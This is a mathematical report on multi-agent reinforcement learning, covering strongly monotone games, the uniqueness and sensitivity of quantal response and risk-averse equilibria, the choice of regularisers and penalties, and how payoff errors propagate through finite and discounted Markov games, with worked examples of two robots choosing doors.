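The game is strongly monotone with modulus α > 0 if, for all z and z′,

⟨G(z) − G(z′), z − z′⟩ ≥ α‖z − z′‖².

From here on, α denotes this modulus, no longer the worth of the corridor. With one player, the condition means that the player's cost is strongly convex. With several players, the left side also contains products of one player's change and another's, which can be negative enough to cancel the curvature of the players' individual costs.

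Rosen's uniqueness theorem needs only the strict version, in which the left side is positive whenever z and z′ differ. The strong version also bounds how far an equilibrium moves when the game changes. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (Zhang and Mazumdar, 2025) proves this for a game in which each player also faces an imagined adversary, but the argument is general. Let z and z′ be equilibria of games with operators G and G′, respectively.

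1. At z, no player can lower its cost by moving slightly towards another strategy. Hence ⟨G(z), y − z⟩ ≥ 0 for every y, a condition known as a variational inequality.
2. Put y = z′. The same condition for the second game gives ⟨G′(z′), z − z′⟩ ≥ 0. Together they imply ⟨G(z) − G′(z′), z − z′⟩ ≤ 0.
3. Subtract and add G′(z) in the first factor: ⟨G′(z) − G′(z′), z − z′⟩ ≤ ⟨G′(z) − G(z), z − z′⟩.
4. If G′ is strongly monotone, the left side is at least α‖z − z′‖². The right side is at most ‖G′(z) − G(z)‖\* ‖z − z′‖. Dividing gives

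‖z − z′‖ ≤ ‖G′(z) − G(z)‖\* / α.

The equilibrium changes by at most the change in the operator divided by α. The regularisers cancel in G′(z) − G(z), which leaves only the payoff errors, averaged over the other players' policies. No entry of that average exceeds δ. If the two games are the same, the bound is zero, so the equilibrium must be unique.

The proof requires only one of the two games to be strongly monotone. If the true regularised game is strongly monotone, every equilibrium of the estimated game lies within the bound, even if there are several.

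To find α, Zhang and Mazumdar differentiate G. The game is strongly monotone with modulus α exactly when the symmetric part of the matrix of derivatives has no eigenvalue below α at any z. For the robots, we can use their probabilities of going left, x and y, as the variables. The diagonal entries of the matrix are then λ/(x(1 − x)) and λ/(y(1 − y)), which are never below 4λ, and both off-diagonal entries are −2. The smallest eigenvalue occurs at the uniform policies and gives α = 4λ − 2. This is positive exactly when λ > ½, and the bound on the change in probability, d/(4λ − 2), is the rate calculated above.

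The other eigenvalue at the uniform policies, 4λ + 2, determines the response to errors that push the robots in opposite directions. If one robot overvalues the left door and the other overvalues the right door by the same amount, each robot's probability moves by only d/(4λ + 2). At λ = 0.6 that is 0.23d, about half of a lone player's response and a tenth of the response to a shared error. An error in only one robot's payoffs is the average of a shared error and an opposite one. It moves that robot's probability by 1.36d and its partner's by 1.14d, even though the partner's payoffs are correct.

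The same pattern appears in Feinstein's example, in which two players choose numbers and one wants x times the other's number. If each player's cost is half the squared distance from its preferred number, α is (1 − x)/2. At x = 1, α reaches zero and the single equilibrium becomes a line of equilibria.

*Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games* (2022) adds λ times each player's entropy to a potential function, a single function whose changes match each player's gain from changing its own strategy. The robots receive the same payoff, so their potential is its expected value, and G is minus the gradient of the regularised potential. G is therefore monotone when the regularised potential is concave in all strategies jointly. At λ = 0.25 it is concave in each robot's strategy separately but not jointly, because it has two peaks, where both robots go left with probability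 0.98 or 0.02, and a saddle between them at ½.

*DICE* (2026), a method for coordinating several language models, separates the two contributions to α. The payoffs can reduce α by at most a coupling constant L_c, while the entropy terms increase it by adding curvature. In the probabilities x and y, the robots' coupling constant is 2 and their curvature is at least 4λ. A designer who can bound the coupling in advance can therefore choose λ large enough for the curvature to exceed it.

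### No continuous choice below the threshold

A learner with λ < ½ could try to avoid jumps by choosing carefully among the equilibria. With a tilt of d, the probability x of going left in equilibrium satisfies

d = λ log(x/(1 − x)) − (2x − 1),

so each value of x is an equilibrium for exactly one tilt. At λ = 0.25, a tilt below −0.266 leaves only one equilibrium, in which the robots mostly go right. Above 0.266 there is again only one, in which they mostly go left. In between there are three.

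No rule can return one equilibrium for every tilt and vary continuously with the tilt. As d rises from −1 to 1, x would have to climb from near 0 to near 1, passing 0.146 before it first reached 0.854. But 0.146 is an equilibrium only at d = 0.266, and 0.854 only at d = −0.266, so d would have to reach the larger value before the smaller one, which is impossible while d is rising. The same argument applies for every λ below ½, with 0.146 and 0.854 replaced by the two turning points where x(1 − x) = λ/2.

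The jump stays large until λ is close to the threshold. If the robots always choose the better equilibrium, then at λ = 0.25 their probability of going left jumps from 0.02 to 0.98 as the tilt changes sign. At λ = 0.45 it still jumps from 0.24 to 0.76, although the range of tilts with several equilibria has shrunk to about ±0.02.

Each outer equilibrium is quite stable. At a probability of 0.98 and λ = 0.25, a small tilt d moves the probability by only 0.10d, compared with 0.08d if the partner did not react. At the middle equilibrium, a tilt towards the left door lowers the probability of going left by about the size of the tilt. Robots that have settled on a door could therefore tolerate moderate errors by staying with the equilibrium nearest to their current policy. Their policy would then depend on its history as well as on Q̂, and they would still have to jump if the tilt exceeded 0.266.

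*Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) studies such history dependence in games with two players and two actions. Temporarily raising the exploration rate, which corresponds to λ, can move the players from one equilibrium to another. In some of these games, the result depends on whether both players explore at the same time. If the robots have settled on the right door although the payoffs slightly favour the left, raising λ from 0.25 to 0.6 removes their equilibrium, and they end up going left when λ slowly returns to 0.25.

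### Opposed interests

Write A for the first player's payoff table and B for the second's, both with the first player's actions as rows. If the players' strategies change by Δ₁ and Δ₂, the payoffs contribute

−⟨Δ₁, (A + B)Δ₂⟩

to the left side of the monotonicity condition. Only the sum of the two tables matters. For the robots A and B are equal, so their effects add up. In a zero-sum game B = −A and the term vanishes. (It also vanishes if the payoffs always add up to the same constant, because the entries of Δ₁ and of Δ₂ sum to zero.) The regularisers alone then determine α, and any λ > 0 makes the game strongly monotone.

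*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) relies on this uniqueness to infer players' rewards and degree of randomness from observed play. It considers two-player zero-sum games with entropy regularisation, which have one QRE at every positive λ. Negative entropy is strongly convex with modulus 1 in ℓ1, so α equals λ when a joint change is measured by the square root of the sum of the players' squared ℓ1 changes. Payoff errors of up to δ for each player then move the equilibrium policies by at most √2 δ/λ, where the √2 comes from combining both players' errors. With entropy, this bound also holds for the first section's zero-sum game at every stake w, although that game's Nash equilibrium becomes arbitrarily sensitive as w shrinks.

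Each player may make its own errors, so estimates of a zero-sum game are rarely exactly zero-sum. The bound still applies, because only the true game has to be strongly monotone.

In a variant of the door game, the first robot earns 1 if both robots pick the same door, and the second earns 1 if they pick different doors. The derivative matrix then has off-diagonal entries of −2 and +2, which cancel in its symmetric part and leave α = 4λ. At λ = 0.25, a tilt of d in the first robot's payoffs raises its probability of going left by 0.2d and lowers the second robot's by 0.4d. The first robot's probability would rise by d if the second robot's policy were fixed, but the second robot's reaction opposes the change and damps it.

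This does not follow from the contraction argument. At λ = 0.25 the slope of each reply has size 2, as in the coordination game. If the robots repeatedly reply to each other's last policy, a small deviation from the uniform policies doubles in every round. The robots end up cycling around the equilibrium, even though it is unique and stable under payoff errors. A learner may therefore need a better method than repeated replies to find the equilibrium, even when the stability bound is good.

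Multiplying a player's payoffs and its λ by the same positive number does not change its behaviour, but it does change A + B. Rosen's condition allows for this by giving each player a positive weight. If B = −A/2, for example, A + B is not zero, but doubling the second player's weight makes the payoff terms cancel, so any positive λ is again enough.

### More than two players

Suppose n robots choose between the doors and each earns 1 for every other robot that makes the same choice. The smallest eigenvalue is 4λ − 2(n − 1), so ten robots need λ > 4.5. If the robots instead stand in a ring and each earns 1 for each of its two neighbours that makes the same choice, the smallest eigenvalue is at least 4λ − 4, so λ > 1 is enough for any number of robots.

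*Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) derives a condition of this kind for general network games, in which each player plays a separate two-player game with each neighbour. Earlier work had suggested that learning becomes less stable as players are added, and the paper shows that the network's structure also matters. If every pair of neighbours plays a zero-sum game, any positive exploration rates suffice. Methods from economics give similar conditions. *A Variational Approach to Network Games* (Melo, 2018) relates uniqueness and the response of equilibria to the curvature of players' own payoffs, the strength of their interaction and the lowest eigenvalue of the network. *A variational inequality framework for network games* (Parise and Ozdaglar, 2019) uses several measures of the network for the same purpose.

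Every player needs some curvature, even when interests are opposed. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) illustrates this with a seven-player zero-sum network game. Without exploration, the game has several equilibria, and exploration by only some players does not ensure a unique outcome. When all seven explore, learning converges to a single QRE.

*Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics* (2023) shows that enough exploration makes any finite game monotone. The amount required varies greatly between games. In the simulations of *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024), the critical exploration rate rises with the number of players and with the correlation between their payoffs. Below that rate, when payoffs are positively correlated, learning can end at any of several fixed points. The simulations cover large random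 games, but their results agree with the two-player calculation, in which shared interests raise the threshold and opposed interests remove it.

### Is a quantal response equilibrium unique?

The QRE is not always unique, since the door game has three at λ = 0.25. Descriptions of the concept often suggest that it is. For example, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls the QRE useful for algorithms that "converge to a unique equilibrium", in a sentence that sets no condition on the game.

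McKelvey and Palfrey prove that a QRE exists and that logit equilibria (the QRE with softmax replies) approach Nash equilibria as the randomness vanishes. Their uniqueness result concerns selection among Nash equilibria. When λ is very large, there is a single logit equilibrium, which is close to uniform play. The curve of equilibria that starts there, called the principal branch, leads to exactly one Nash equilibrium in almost every game as λ falls towards zero.

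Other equilibria can exist alongside the principal branch at the same λ. Bland and Turocy restate McKelvey and Palfrey's result that the number of logit equilibria at a given λ is odd in almost all cases. The additional equilibria lie on curves that connect pairs of Nash equilibria and turn back at some positive λ.

Yi (1999), in *A Quantal Response Equilibrium Model of Order Statistic Games*, states that logit equilibria are not unique in general. If a finite game has several strict Nash equilibria, each is the limit of logit equilibria, so the game has several logit equilibria once λ is small enough. Yi also describes an exception with a continuum of actions, a game in which players choose effort levels and the lowest effort determines what everyone receives. This game has a continuum of strict Nash equilibria, but Anderson, Goeree and Holt had earlier found that it has a single logit equilibrium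 at every level of noise.

Tracing the principal branch doesn't make the policy stable either. *A Dynamic Homotopy Interpretation of Quantal Response Equilibrium Correspondences* shows that in games with two players and two actions, the branch leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium. In the door game, this is the equilibrium whose action is best against a partner that goes left half the time. The robots would therefore go left if the corridor is worth slightly less than 1 and right if it is worth slightly more, so the traced policy jumps at the same point as the rule that picks the better Nash equilibrium. If the path stops at λ = 0.25, the probability of going left still jumps from 0.98 to 0.02. The jump disappears only if the path stops at λ ≥ ½.

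## What a risk penalty contributes

The thresholds for λ have so far depended on the payoffs. If Q-values lie between 0 and 10, for example, the contraction argument for two players needs λ > 5. A learner that does not yet know its Q-values therefore cannot tell how large λ must be. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2025), in *Tractable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Behavioral Economics*, found conditions that do not involve the payoffs. In their model, each player regularises its strategy and also guards against the randomness of the others' actions. They wanted equilibria that are easy to compute, but Zhang and Mazumdar then showed that the same model can also limit how far an equilibrium moves when the payoffs contain errors.

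### Convex risk measures

A risk measure ρ assigns a number to a random payoff X, and a higher number means a worse gamble. It is convex if it meets three conditions:

- If X never pays more than Y, then ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y).
- Adding a certain amount m to X lowers ρ(X) by m.
- The risk of a mixture of two payoffs is at most the same mixture of their risks, so diversifying never hurts.

The first two conditions ensure that if no payoff is wrong by more than δ, then ρ, the value of the gamble, is wrong by at most δ. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) uses this bound for games in which one player moves first. The bound does not limit how much errors in the payoffs can change the policy.

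A theorem by Föllmer and Schied (2002) gives every convex risk measure on finitely many outcomes a second form:

ρ(X) = max over p of [expected value of −X under p, minus D(p)].

Here p is the imagined adversary's choice, and D(p) is the penalty it incurs. In a game, the outcomes are the opponents' actions, and the penalty D(p, q) also depends on the true distribution q of those actions.

With the penalty KL(p‖q)/τ, the measure is called entropic risk, and the gamble is worth

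−ρ(X) = −(1/τ) log E[exp(−τX)],

where E is the expectation under q. Take an even chance of 4 or 0. Its expected payoff is 2, but at τ = 1 it is worth only 0.675. The adversary raises the probability of getting nothing from 0.5 to 0.982, which reduces the expected payoff to 0.072, and pays a penalty of 0.603 for doing so. At τ = 0.1 the gamble is worth 1.80, and at τ = 10 only 0.07.

The adversary's best choice p gives each outcome a probability proportional to q exp(−τX). This is a softmax with reference distribution q and temperature 1/τ, so the one-agent bound applies. If the payoffs change by at most δ, p changes by at most τδ in ℓ1.

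Mazumdar and colleagues model players as averse to the randomness in their opponents' actions but not in their own. If players were also averse to their own randomness, an equilibrium might not exist. In the main version of the model, a player first averages its payoff over its own actions and then assesses the remaining risk, so it can reduce that risk by mixing its actions. Suppose a robot at the doors earns 1 for matching its partner and 0 otherwise, and the partner goes left half the time. At τ = 1, choosing either door with certainty has a risk-adjusted value of 0.38. Choosing each door with equal probability has a value of 0.5, because the robot's expected payoff is then 0.5 whatever the partner does.

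### The risk-averse quantal response equilibrium

Write Rᵢ for player i's payoff table, with its own actions as rows, and π₋ᵢ for the opponent's strategy. Player i minimises

fᵢ(π) = max over pᵢ of [−⟨πᵢ, Rᵢpᵢ⟩ − Dᵢ(pᵢ, π₋ᵢ)] + λh(πᵢ).

A risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (RQE) is a pair of strategies in which neither player can lower this cost by changing only their own strategy. An RQE always exists because each player's cost is convex in that player's strategy. Gonzales and colleagues use the same kind of equilibrium.

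Risk aversion without a regulariser does not make games well behaved, and it can even destroy helpful structure. In Mazumdar and colleagues' example, one player wins 1 from the other if their actions match. If the first player is very risk-averse, it may accept a lower expected payoff to reduce its risk, which also benefits its opponent. The players' interests are then no longer strictly opposed, even though the payoffs sum to zero.

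To analyse the equilibrium, Mazumdar and colleagues turn each imagined adversary into a player in its own right. This lifted game has four players. Player i chooses πᵢ to minimise

Jᵢ = −⟨πᵢ, Rᵢpᵢ⟩ − Dᵢ(pᵢ, π₋ᵢ) + λh(πᵢ),

and its adversary chooses pᵢ to maximise the same quantity. The strategies π₁ and π₂ form an RQE exactly when they are part of a Nash equilibrium of the lifted game. This is because Jᵢ is convex in πᵢ and concave in pᵢ, so a strategy that is best against the worst case is also a best reply to some particular worst-case p.

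The lifted game replaces the opponent's strategy in a player's payoff with a version chosen by the player's adversary. The opponent's actual strategy then affects the player only through the penalty for the adversary's departure from it. The payoff tables therefore connect each player only to its own adversary, with which it plays a zero-sum game.

### Why the payoffs cancel

The lifted game's gradient operator G has one component for each of the four players:

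- for player i: −Rᵢpᵢ + λ∇h(πᵢ);
- for adversary i: Rᵢᵀπᵢ + ∇ₚDᵢ(pᵢ, π₋ᵢ).

If player i's strategy changes by Δπ and its adversary's by Δp, the payoffs contribute the following to the left side of the strong monotonicity condition:

−⟨Δπ, RᵢΔp⟩ + ⟨Δp, RᵢᵀΔπ⟩ = 0.

The two terms cancel for every payoff table, as they do in any zero-sum game. The modulus α of the lifted game therefore depends only on the regularisers and the penalties, which a designer can choose before the agents learn any Q-values.

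Zhang and Mazumdar use this to bound how far the equilibrium moves. Let z contain all four strategies at the equilibrium of the true tables, and z′ those at the equilibrium of tables with errors of up to δ. Let k₁ and k₂ be the number of actions available to each player.

1. By the argument already given for strongly monotone games, ‖z − z′‖₂ ≤ ‖G′(z) − G(z)‖₂/α.
2. As before, only averaged payoff errors of at most δ remain in G′(z) − G(z). They now form four lists, one for each player and each adversary.
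3. A list with k entries therefore has an ℓ2 norm of at most √k δ.
4. Two of the lists have k₁ entries and two have k₂. Adding their norms gives

‖π − π′‖₂ ≤ 2(√k₁ + √k₂) δ/α.

Line 4 makes the bound looser than necessary by adding the norms of the separate lists. The ℓ2 norm of the lists together is the square root of the sum of their squared norms, which gives a constant of √(2k₁ + 2k₂)/α. This improvement, derived in this report, halves the bound when both players have the same number of actions. For ten actions each, the constant falls from 12.6/α to 6.3/α.

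*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) applies the same method outside reinforcement learning with Q-functions, to learning from preferences. It proves that the KL divergence between two risk-adjusted equilibria is at most the squared difference in the preferences divided by the squared modulus. By Pinsker's inequality, the ℓ1 distance between the equilibria is then at most √2 times the difference in preferences divided by the modulus.

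### Which regularisers work

The bound is only useful if α is positive. Once the payoffs have cancelled, the remaining conditions link player 1's strategy π₁ to p₂, which is the second adversary's distorted version of that strategy, and likewise π₂ to p₁. Proposition 3.5 of Zhang and Mazumdar gives one necessary and one sufficient condition:

- It is necessary that λh has curvature of at least α, and that each penalty D(p, π) has curvature of at least α in p.
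- It is sufficient that D is convex in p and π jointly, that half its curvature in p is at least α, and that the curvature of λh exceeds half the curvature of D in π by at least α.

They conclude that for common penalties and regularisers, one can always choose λ large enough to make α positive. The penalties include all f-divergences (a family that contains KL) and ℓp norms, and the regularisers include negative entropy and the log barrier.

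Norms fail the necessary condition. For example, the penalty ‖p − π‖₁ is piecewise linear in p, so increasing λ adds no curvature. In fact, no metric can be strictly convex in p. If one were, the midpoint between two strategies would be less than half their distance from each, so the path through the midpoint would be shorter than the direct distance, contradicting the triangle inequality. Zhang and Mazumdar nevertheless assume a metric in their result on discounted games.

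For KL, the answer depends on the regulariser. When h and D are sums over actions, the lifted game's condition can be checked one action at a time. Let π be the probability that a player gives to an action, and p the probability that the other player's adversary gives to it. The condition for positive curvature is

4 × λh″(π) × D_pp > (D_pπ)²,

where D_pp is the second derivative of the penalty in p and D_pπ its mixed derivative. With the penalty KL(p‖π)/τ, these are 1/(τp) and −1/(τπ). Negative entropy has h″ = 1/π. For the log barrier, h″ = 1/π², as *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026) derives for its own purposes. Substituting these gives the first two rows of this table, and the third comes from the same calculation with the arguments of KL exchanged.

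| Penalty | Regulariser | Condition at each action | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(p‖π)/τ | Negative entropy | π > p/(4λτ) | Never everywhere, however large λ is |
| KL(p‖π)/τ | Log barrier | p < 4λτ | Everywhere if λτ > ¼ |
| KL(π‖p)/τ | Negative entropy | 4λτ > 1 | Everywhere if λτ > ¼, but α is zero |

With KL and entropy, the condition fails at actions that the player almost never takes but the adversary considers likely. At λτ = 10 and p = ½, this happens when π is below 0.0125. A larger λ shrinks the region where the condition fails but doesn't eliminate it. The log barrier's curvature grows faster than entropy's as π approaches zero, fast enough to offset the penalty's mixed derivative.

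Zhang and Mazumdar (2026), in *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion*, give the results for the last two rows. They allow the players to differ and require 16λ₁λ₂τ₁τ₂ > 1, so greater risk aversion in one player can make up for less in another. For identical players, the condition becomes λτ > ¼, whereas Mazumdar and colleagues had required λτ ≥ 1 for their method of computing an RQE. In the last row, the equilibrium is unique, but the adversary's curvature approaches zero as π approaches zero, so the theorem gives no Lipschitz constant.

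Mazumdar and colleagues also report that their stricter condition allows realistic behaviour, because suitable parameters reproduce people's average play in 13 laboratory games to within 1%. This is a weak test, because each game has two players with two actions each, so the model has four parameters to fit only two probabilities.

### A game with several risk-averse equilibria

The 2026 paper does not list KL with entropy among the pairs that work, but its gridworld experiment uses this pair. Zhang and Mazumdar acknowledge that some of their experiments fall outside the theory. They avoided the log barrier in the gridworld because its unbounded penalty made training unstable. With λ = 0.2 and τ = 5, ten risk-averse training runs were more consistent than ten risk-neutral ones.

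The failure of the condition is more than a gap in the proof. Suppose that two robots with the gridworld experiment's λ and τ face these payoffs, which are the same for both:

| | Other goes left | Other goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Go left** | 3.2 | 0 |
| **Go right** | 2 | 3 |

We calculated that this stage game has at least three RQEs. In the first, the robots almost never go left; in the second, each goes left with probability 0.007; and in the third, with probability 0.12. As in the door game without risk aversion, any rule for choosing among such equilibria must make the policy jump at some point as the payoff for going left changes.

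Similar games exist for every λ and τ. Let c be the amount by which the other robot's going left, instead of right, raises a robot's gain from going left itself (here 4.2). At a symmetric equilibrium, the slope of a robot's reply to its partner's probability of going left is

cP/(λ + τc²XP), where X = π(1 − π) and P = p(1 − p).

The largest slope over all values of c is ½√(P/(λτX)). It exceeds 1 exactly when X < P/(4λτ), which is when the condition fails in the two-action case. The other payoffs can be set to place an equilibrium at any chosen π and p, and if the slope there exceeds 1, there must be further equilibria on either side. So for KL with entropy, no single λ is large enough for all payoffs.

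The claim becomes true if the payoffs are bounded. Softmax gives each of k actions a probability of at least exp(−M/λ)/k when payoffs lie between 0 and M, so no equilibrium lies in the region of failure if 4λτ > k exp(M/λ). But this condition depends on the payoffs, and the lifted game was supposed to remove that dependence. For two actions, τ = 1 and Q-values of up to 10, λ must be at least about 4.6, only slightly less than the 5 that suffices without risk aversion.

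### More risk aversion is not always better

For KL with the log barrier and identical players, the smallest curvature occurs where π and p are both 1. Solving for it gives a modulus, worked here, of

α = ½[λ + 1/τ − √((λ − 1/τ)² + 1/τ²)].

The table shows what this means for λ = 1 and two actions per player, with Zhang and Mazumdar's original constant.

| τ | α | Bound on ℓ2 policy change per unit of error |
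|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 15 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 11 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 14 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 30 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 58 |

The guarantee is best at τ = 1/λ, where α = λ/2. If τ is too small, the adversary follows the opponent's actual strategy so closely that the players remain strongly coupled. If τ is large, the adversary becomes erratic because its curvature in p can be as low as 1/τ, and α cannot exceed 1/τ.

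These figures cover every payoff table, so they can greatly overstate the sensitivity for a particular one. In the door game where both robots earn 1 for a match, a log barrier with λ = 0.1 leaves three risk-neutral equilibria, in which the robots go left with probability 0.11, 0.5 or 0.89. Raising τ from zero to 3 brings λτ to 0.3 and leaves only the middle one. The general bound is then about 430 times the error, but at this equilibrium a small error moves the two policies by at most 3.3 times its size. The robots achieve this stability by hedging, so they match only half the time, compared with 80% in either outer equilibrium.

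The most damaging error in this case is one that would not affect a risk-neutral robot. Suppose both robots overestimate what they earn when the partner goes right and underestimate what they earn when it goes left, each by an amount that does not depend on which door they take themselves. These errors do not change which door is better for a risk-neutral robot. But they make a partner who goes left appear to be the greater danger to a risk-averse robot, so it goes left more often itself to insure against that.

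### Smoothing and curvature

The regulariser and the penalty are both convex, but the penalty's curvature is in p, the adversary's choice. Maximising over p turns the penalty into its convex conjugate, which is smooth, so the slope of the player's risk-adjusted loss changes gradually with π. This smoothness puts an upper limit on the loss's curvature, but a stable minimiser needs a lower limit.

If the partner is equally likely to go left or right, the risk-adjusted loss at the doors has some curvature, and its second derivative in the probability of going left is τ at the midpoint. But if the partner always goes left, the KL penalty prevents the adversary from choosing any other partner behaviour. The loss is then linear, so all the curvature has to come from λh.

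A player with a fixed opponent shows the difference most clearly. It plays a zero-sum game against its own adversary, in which the player has modulus λ (with entropy) and the adversary 1/τ, both in ℓ1. Let u be the change in the player's policy and v the change in the adversary's. The monotonicity argument then gives λu² + v²/τ ≤ δ(u + v). Taking the worst v yields a bound worked here:

u ≤ (1 + √(1 + λτ)) δ/(2λ).

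This bound equals δ/λ at τ = 0 and increases with τ. At λ = 0.1, the constant multiplying δ rises from 10 without risk aversion to 12 at τ = 10 and 22 at τ = 100. Risk aversion therefore weakens the guarantee for a lone player. It helps only when the opponent also adapts, because the adversary then mediates the interaction between the two players, and the monotonicity condition no longer depends on the payoffs.

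As τ grows without limit, the penalty disappears and the player prepares for the worst that its opponent could do. The same loss of smoothness occurs if a designer replaces the penalty by a hard set, within which the adversary may choose any strategy at no cost. The following example, also worked here, shows what is lost. A player chooses a number x to minimise

max(ax + δ, −ax) + λx²/2,

where the two terms in the maximum are its losses under two possible strategies of the opponent, a is positive, and δ is an error in the first loss.

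Without the error, the best choice is x = 0. With it, the two losses are equal at x = −δ/(2a), and this is the new minimiser as long as a is at least √(λδ/2). At that smallest value of a, the player has moved by

√(δ/(2λ)).

For λ = 1, an error of 0.02 can move the choice by 0.1, and an error of 0.0002 can move it by 0.01, which is 50 times the error. The ratio of movement to error grows without limit as the error shrinks, so no Lipschitz constant holds for every a, even though the regulariser is strongly convex. The one-agent proof does not apply because a tiny error can change which of the two losses is worse, and the slope then jumps from −a to a.

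Strong convexity still limits how far the choice can move. The two objectives differ by at most δ, and adding their optimality conditions shows that the choice moves by at most √(δ/λ).

An entropic penalty that starts from equal probabilities makes the constant finite again. The adversary then shifts gradually from one strategy to the other, and the choice moves by at most ¼√(τ/λ) times the error, for any value of a. At λ = 1 and τ = 100, this bound is 2.5 times the error.

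## How errors travel through time

In a Markov game, the payoff table at a given step includes the values of the states that may follow. An error at a late step therefore affects earlier steps in two ways. The wrong value enters the earlier tables, and it also changes how the players act at the late step, which changes what reaching that step is worth.

### A fixed number of steps

Suppose the game ends after H steps, and every estimate Q̂ is within δ of the equilibrium Q-function. In Gonzales and colleagues' setting, Q is a weighted sum of features, and no feature vector is longer than 1. An error of δ in the weights, measured in ℓ2, then causes an error of at most δ in any Q-value. Gonzales and colleagues state that the policy at each step then differs from the equilibrium policy by at most cδ/μ in ℓ1, where c is a constant and μ is the curvature of each player's own objective. (Curvature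 of that kind does not suffice when several players adapt, so cδ/μ stands here for whatever stage bound actually holds.)

Their Proposition 3 turns these policy changes into a change in value. Let B be an upper bound on the values, and suppose that the players' risk measure for the environment is non-expansive, so that changing the next step's values by x changes its output by at most x. Then the value at the first step changes by an amount of order

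HBδ/μ.

The proof works backwards from the last step.

1. At the last step, a change of Δ in the joint policy, measured in ℓ1, changes the expected payoff by at most MΔ, where M is the largest payoff.
2. At any earlier step, the value changes because the policy there has changed, which contributes at most M times that step's Δ, and because the next step's value has changed. A non-expansive risk measure passes on no more than the second change.
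3. The total is therefore at most the sum of MΔ over all steps, with M at each step covering all the payoffs still to come.

Suppose there are three steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and the joint policy is wrong by 0.1 at each step. The payoffs still to come are at most 3, 2 and 1, so the value changes by at most 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6, out of a possible 3. Proposition 3 uses the same B at every step, which gives 0.9 with B = 3. The step-by-step sum is 5.5 out of a possible 10 for ten steps. For twenty steps it is 21, which guarantees nothing because the value can't change by more than 20. An inequality that Anahtarci and colleagues use would tighten Line 1 by replacing M with half the range of the payoffs. That halves all these sums, but they still grow with the square of the horizon.

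The first two conditions in the definition of a convex risk measure prevent its Lipschitz constant from exceeding 1, so risk about the environment never makes the error grow exponentially with the horizon. Gonzales and colleagues warn that it may do so for general convex risk measures, but their warning assumes that the environment's risk measure can have a constant above 1.

Risk aversion towards the other players causes more trouble, because line 1 holds for expected payoffs but not for risk-adjusted ones. Suppose a player with entropic risk and τ = 1 receives 10 unless its partner takes one particular action, which leaves it with nothing. If the probability of that action rises from 0 to 0.001, the player's risk-adjusted value falls from 10 to 6.86. Under line 1, it could fall by at most 0.02. In the worst case, the factor M becomes (exp(τM) − 1)/(2τ) (derived here). The bound HBδ/μ therefore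 holds for players who are risk-neutral towards each other. With entropic risk, B must be replaced by a quantity that can grow exponentially in τB, unless regularisation keeps all probabilities well above zero.

### From policies back to Q-values

Proposition 3 assumes that the error bound δ holds at every step, whatever the method of estimation. A learner that works backwards doesn't start with that guarantee. It computes Q̂ at each step from its estimate of the next step's value, which depends on the policies it has just computed. If those policies are wrong, Q̂ at the earlier step will be wrong too, even if the learner makes no new mistake.

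An example worked out for this report shows how much this can matter. Two robots, A and B, take turns deciding whether to carry on with a job or stop, for four steps in total. The payoffs are all between 0 and 2. They make the robot whose turn it is indifferent between the two choices, while the other robot gains 1 if the first carries on. Both use softmax with λ = 0.1. Suppose A's estimate of what it will earn by carrying on at step 4 is 0.001 too high.

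| Step | Who decides | Error in its value of carrying on | Change in its probability of carrying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | 0.0010 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | B | 0.0025 | 0.0063 |
| 2 | A | 0.0065 | 0.016 |
| 1 | B | 0.0169 | 0.042 |

At step 4, A becomes slightly more likely to carry on, which is good for B. At step 3, B therefore values carrying on more and becomes more likely to do it, which is good for A, and so on back to step 1. The policy at step 1 moves 17 times as far as the policy at step 4. Only one robot decides at each step, so every stage game is strongly monotone and its policy satisfies the one-agent bound. Proposition 3 still holds, but with δ = 0.0169 instead of 0.001.

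A general bound follows from the same reasoning (also worked here). Suppose that an error of x in the Q-values changes each player's stage policy by at most Cx in ℓ1, and that the opponent's choice of action can change a player's payoff by at most M. For risk-neutral players, the stage game's value then changes by at most

(1 + CM/2) x.

The 1 is the direct effect of the wrong payoffs, and the other term is the effect of the opponent's changed policy. The player's own change of policy adds nothing because the player is maximising, and the maxima of two functions differ by no more than the largest difference between the functions.

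If each step also adds a new error of up to ξ, the error δₕ at step h satisfies

δₕ₋₁ ≤ ξ + (1 + CM/2) δₕ.

Errors can therefore grow geometrically as they travel back. In the example, C is 10 and M is 1, so the bound allows errors to grow by a factor of 6 per step, while the actual factor is about 2.6. Even at 2.6, an error of 0.001 grows to order 1 within about eight steps, and the policies then saturate.

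The factor falls to 1 for a single agent, which has no opponent whose policy could change, and for two-player zero-sum games. The value of a zero-sum game is a maximum over one player's strategies of a minimum over the other's, so changing every payoff by at most x changes the value by at most x. With regularisation, the value must include both players' regularisers for this to hold. In both cases the errors add rather than multiply, reaching at most Hξ after H steps. The factor can exceed 1 in general-sum games, because a small change in one player's policy may greatly reduce another's payoff.

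### Games without a last step

A discounted game may continue for ever, so there is no last step to work back from. Its Q-function is instead a fixed point of an operator that computes the Q-values of one step from those of the next. Zhang and Mazumdar define the risk-averse version as

(TQ)ᵢ(s, a) = rᵢ(s, a) + γ min over P̃ of {E[Vᵢ(Q(s′, ·))] + Dᵉ(P̃, P(· | s, a))},

where Vᵢ(Q(s′, ·)) is player i's value at the RQE of the stage game in s′, and E is the expectation when s′ follows P̃. A further imagined adversary chooses P̃, the distribution of the next state, and incurs the penalty Dᵉ for departing from the true one. Nash Q-learning uses the same construction with a Nash equilibrium and no adversaries.

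If T is a contraction with factor γ₀ < 1, applying it repeatedly leads to its only fixed point. Players who play the RQE of every stage game at that point are playing an RQE of the whole Markov game. If each application of T adds an error of up to ξ, the contraction keeps the final error in Q to at most ξ/(1 − γ₀), which is 10ξ for γ₀ = 0.9. The stage bound converts this into a bound on the error in the policy.
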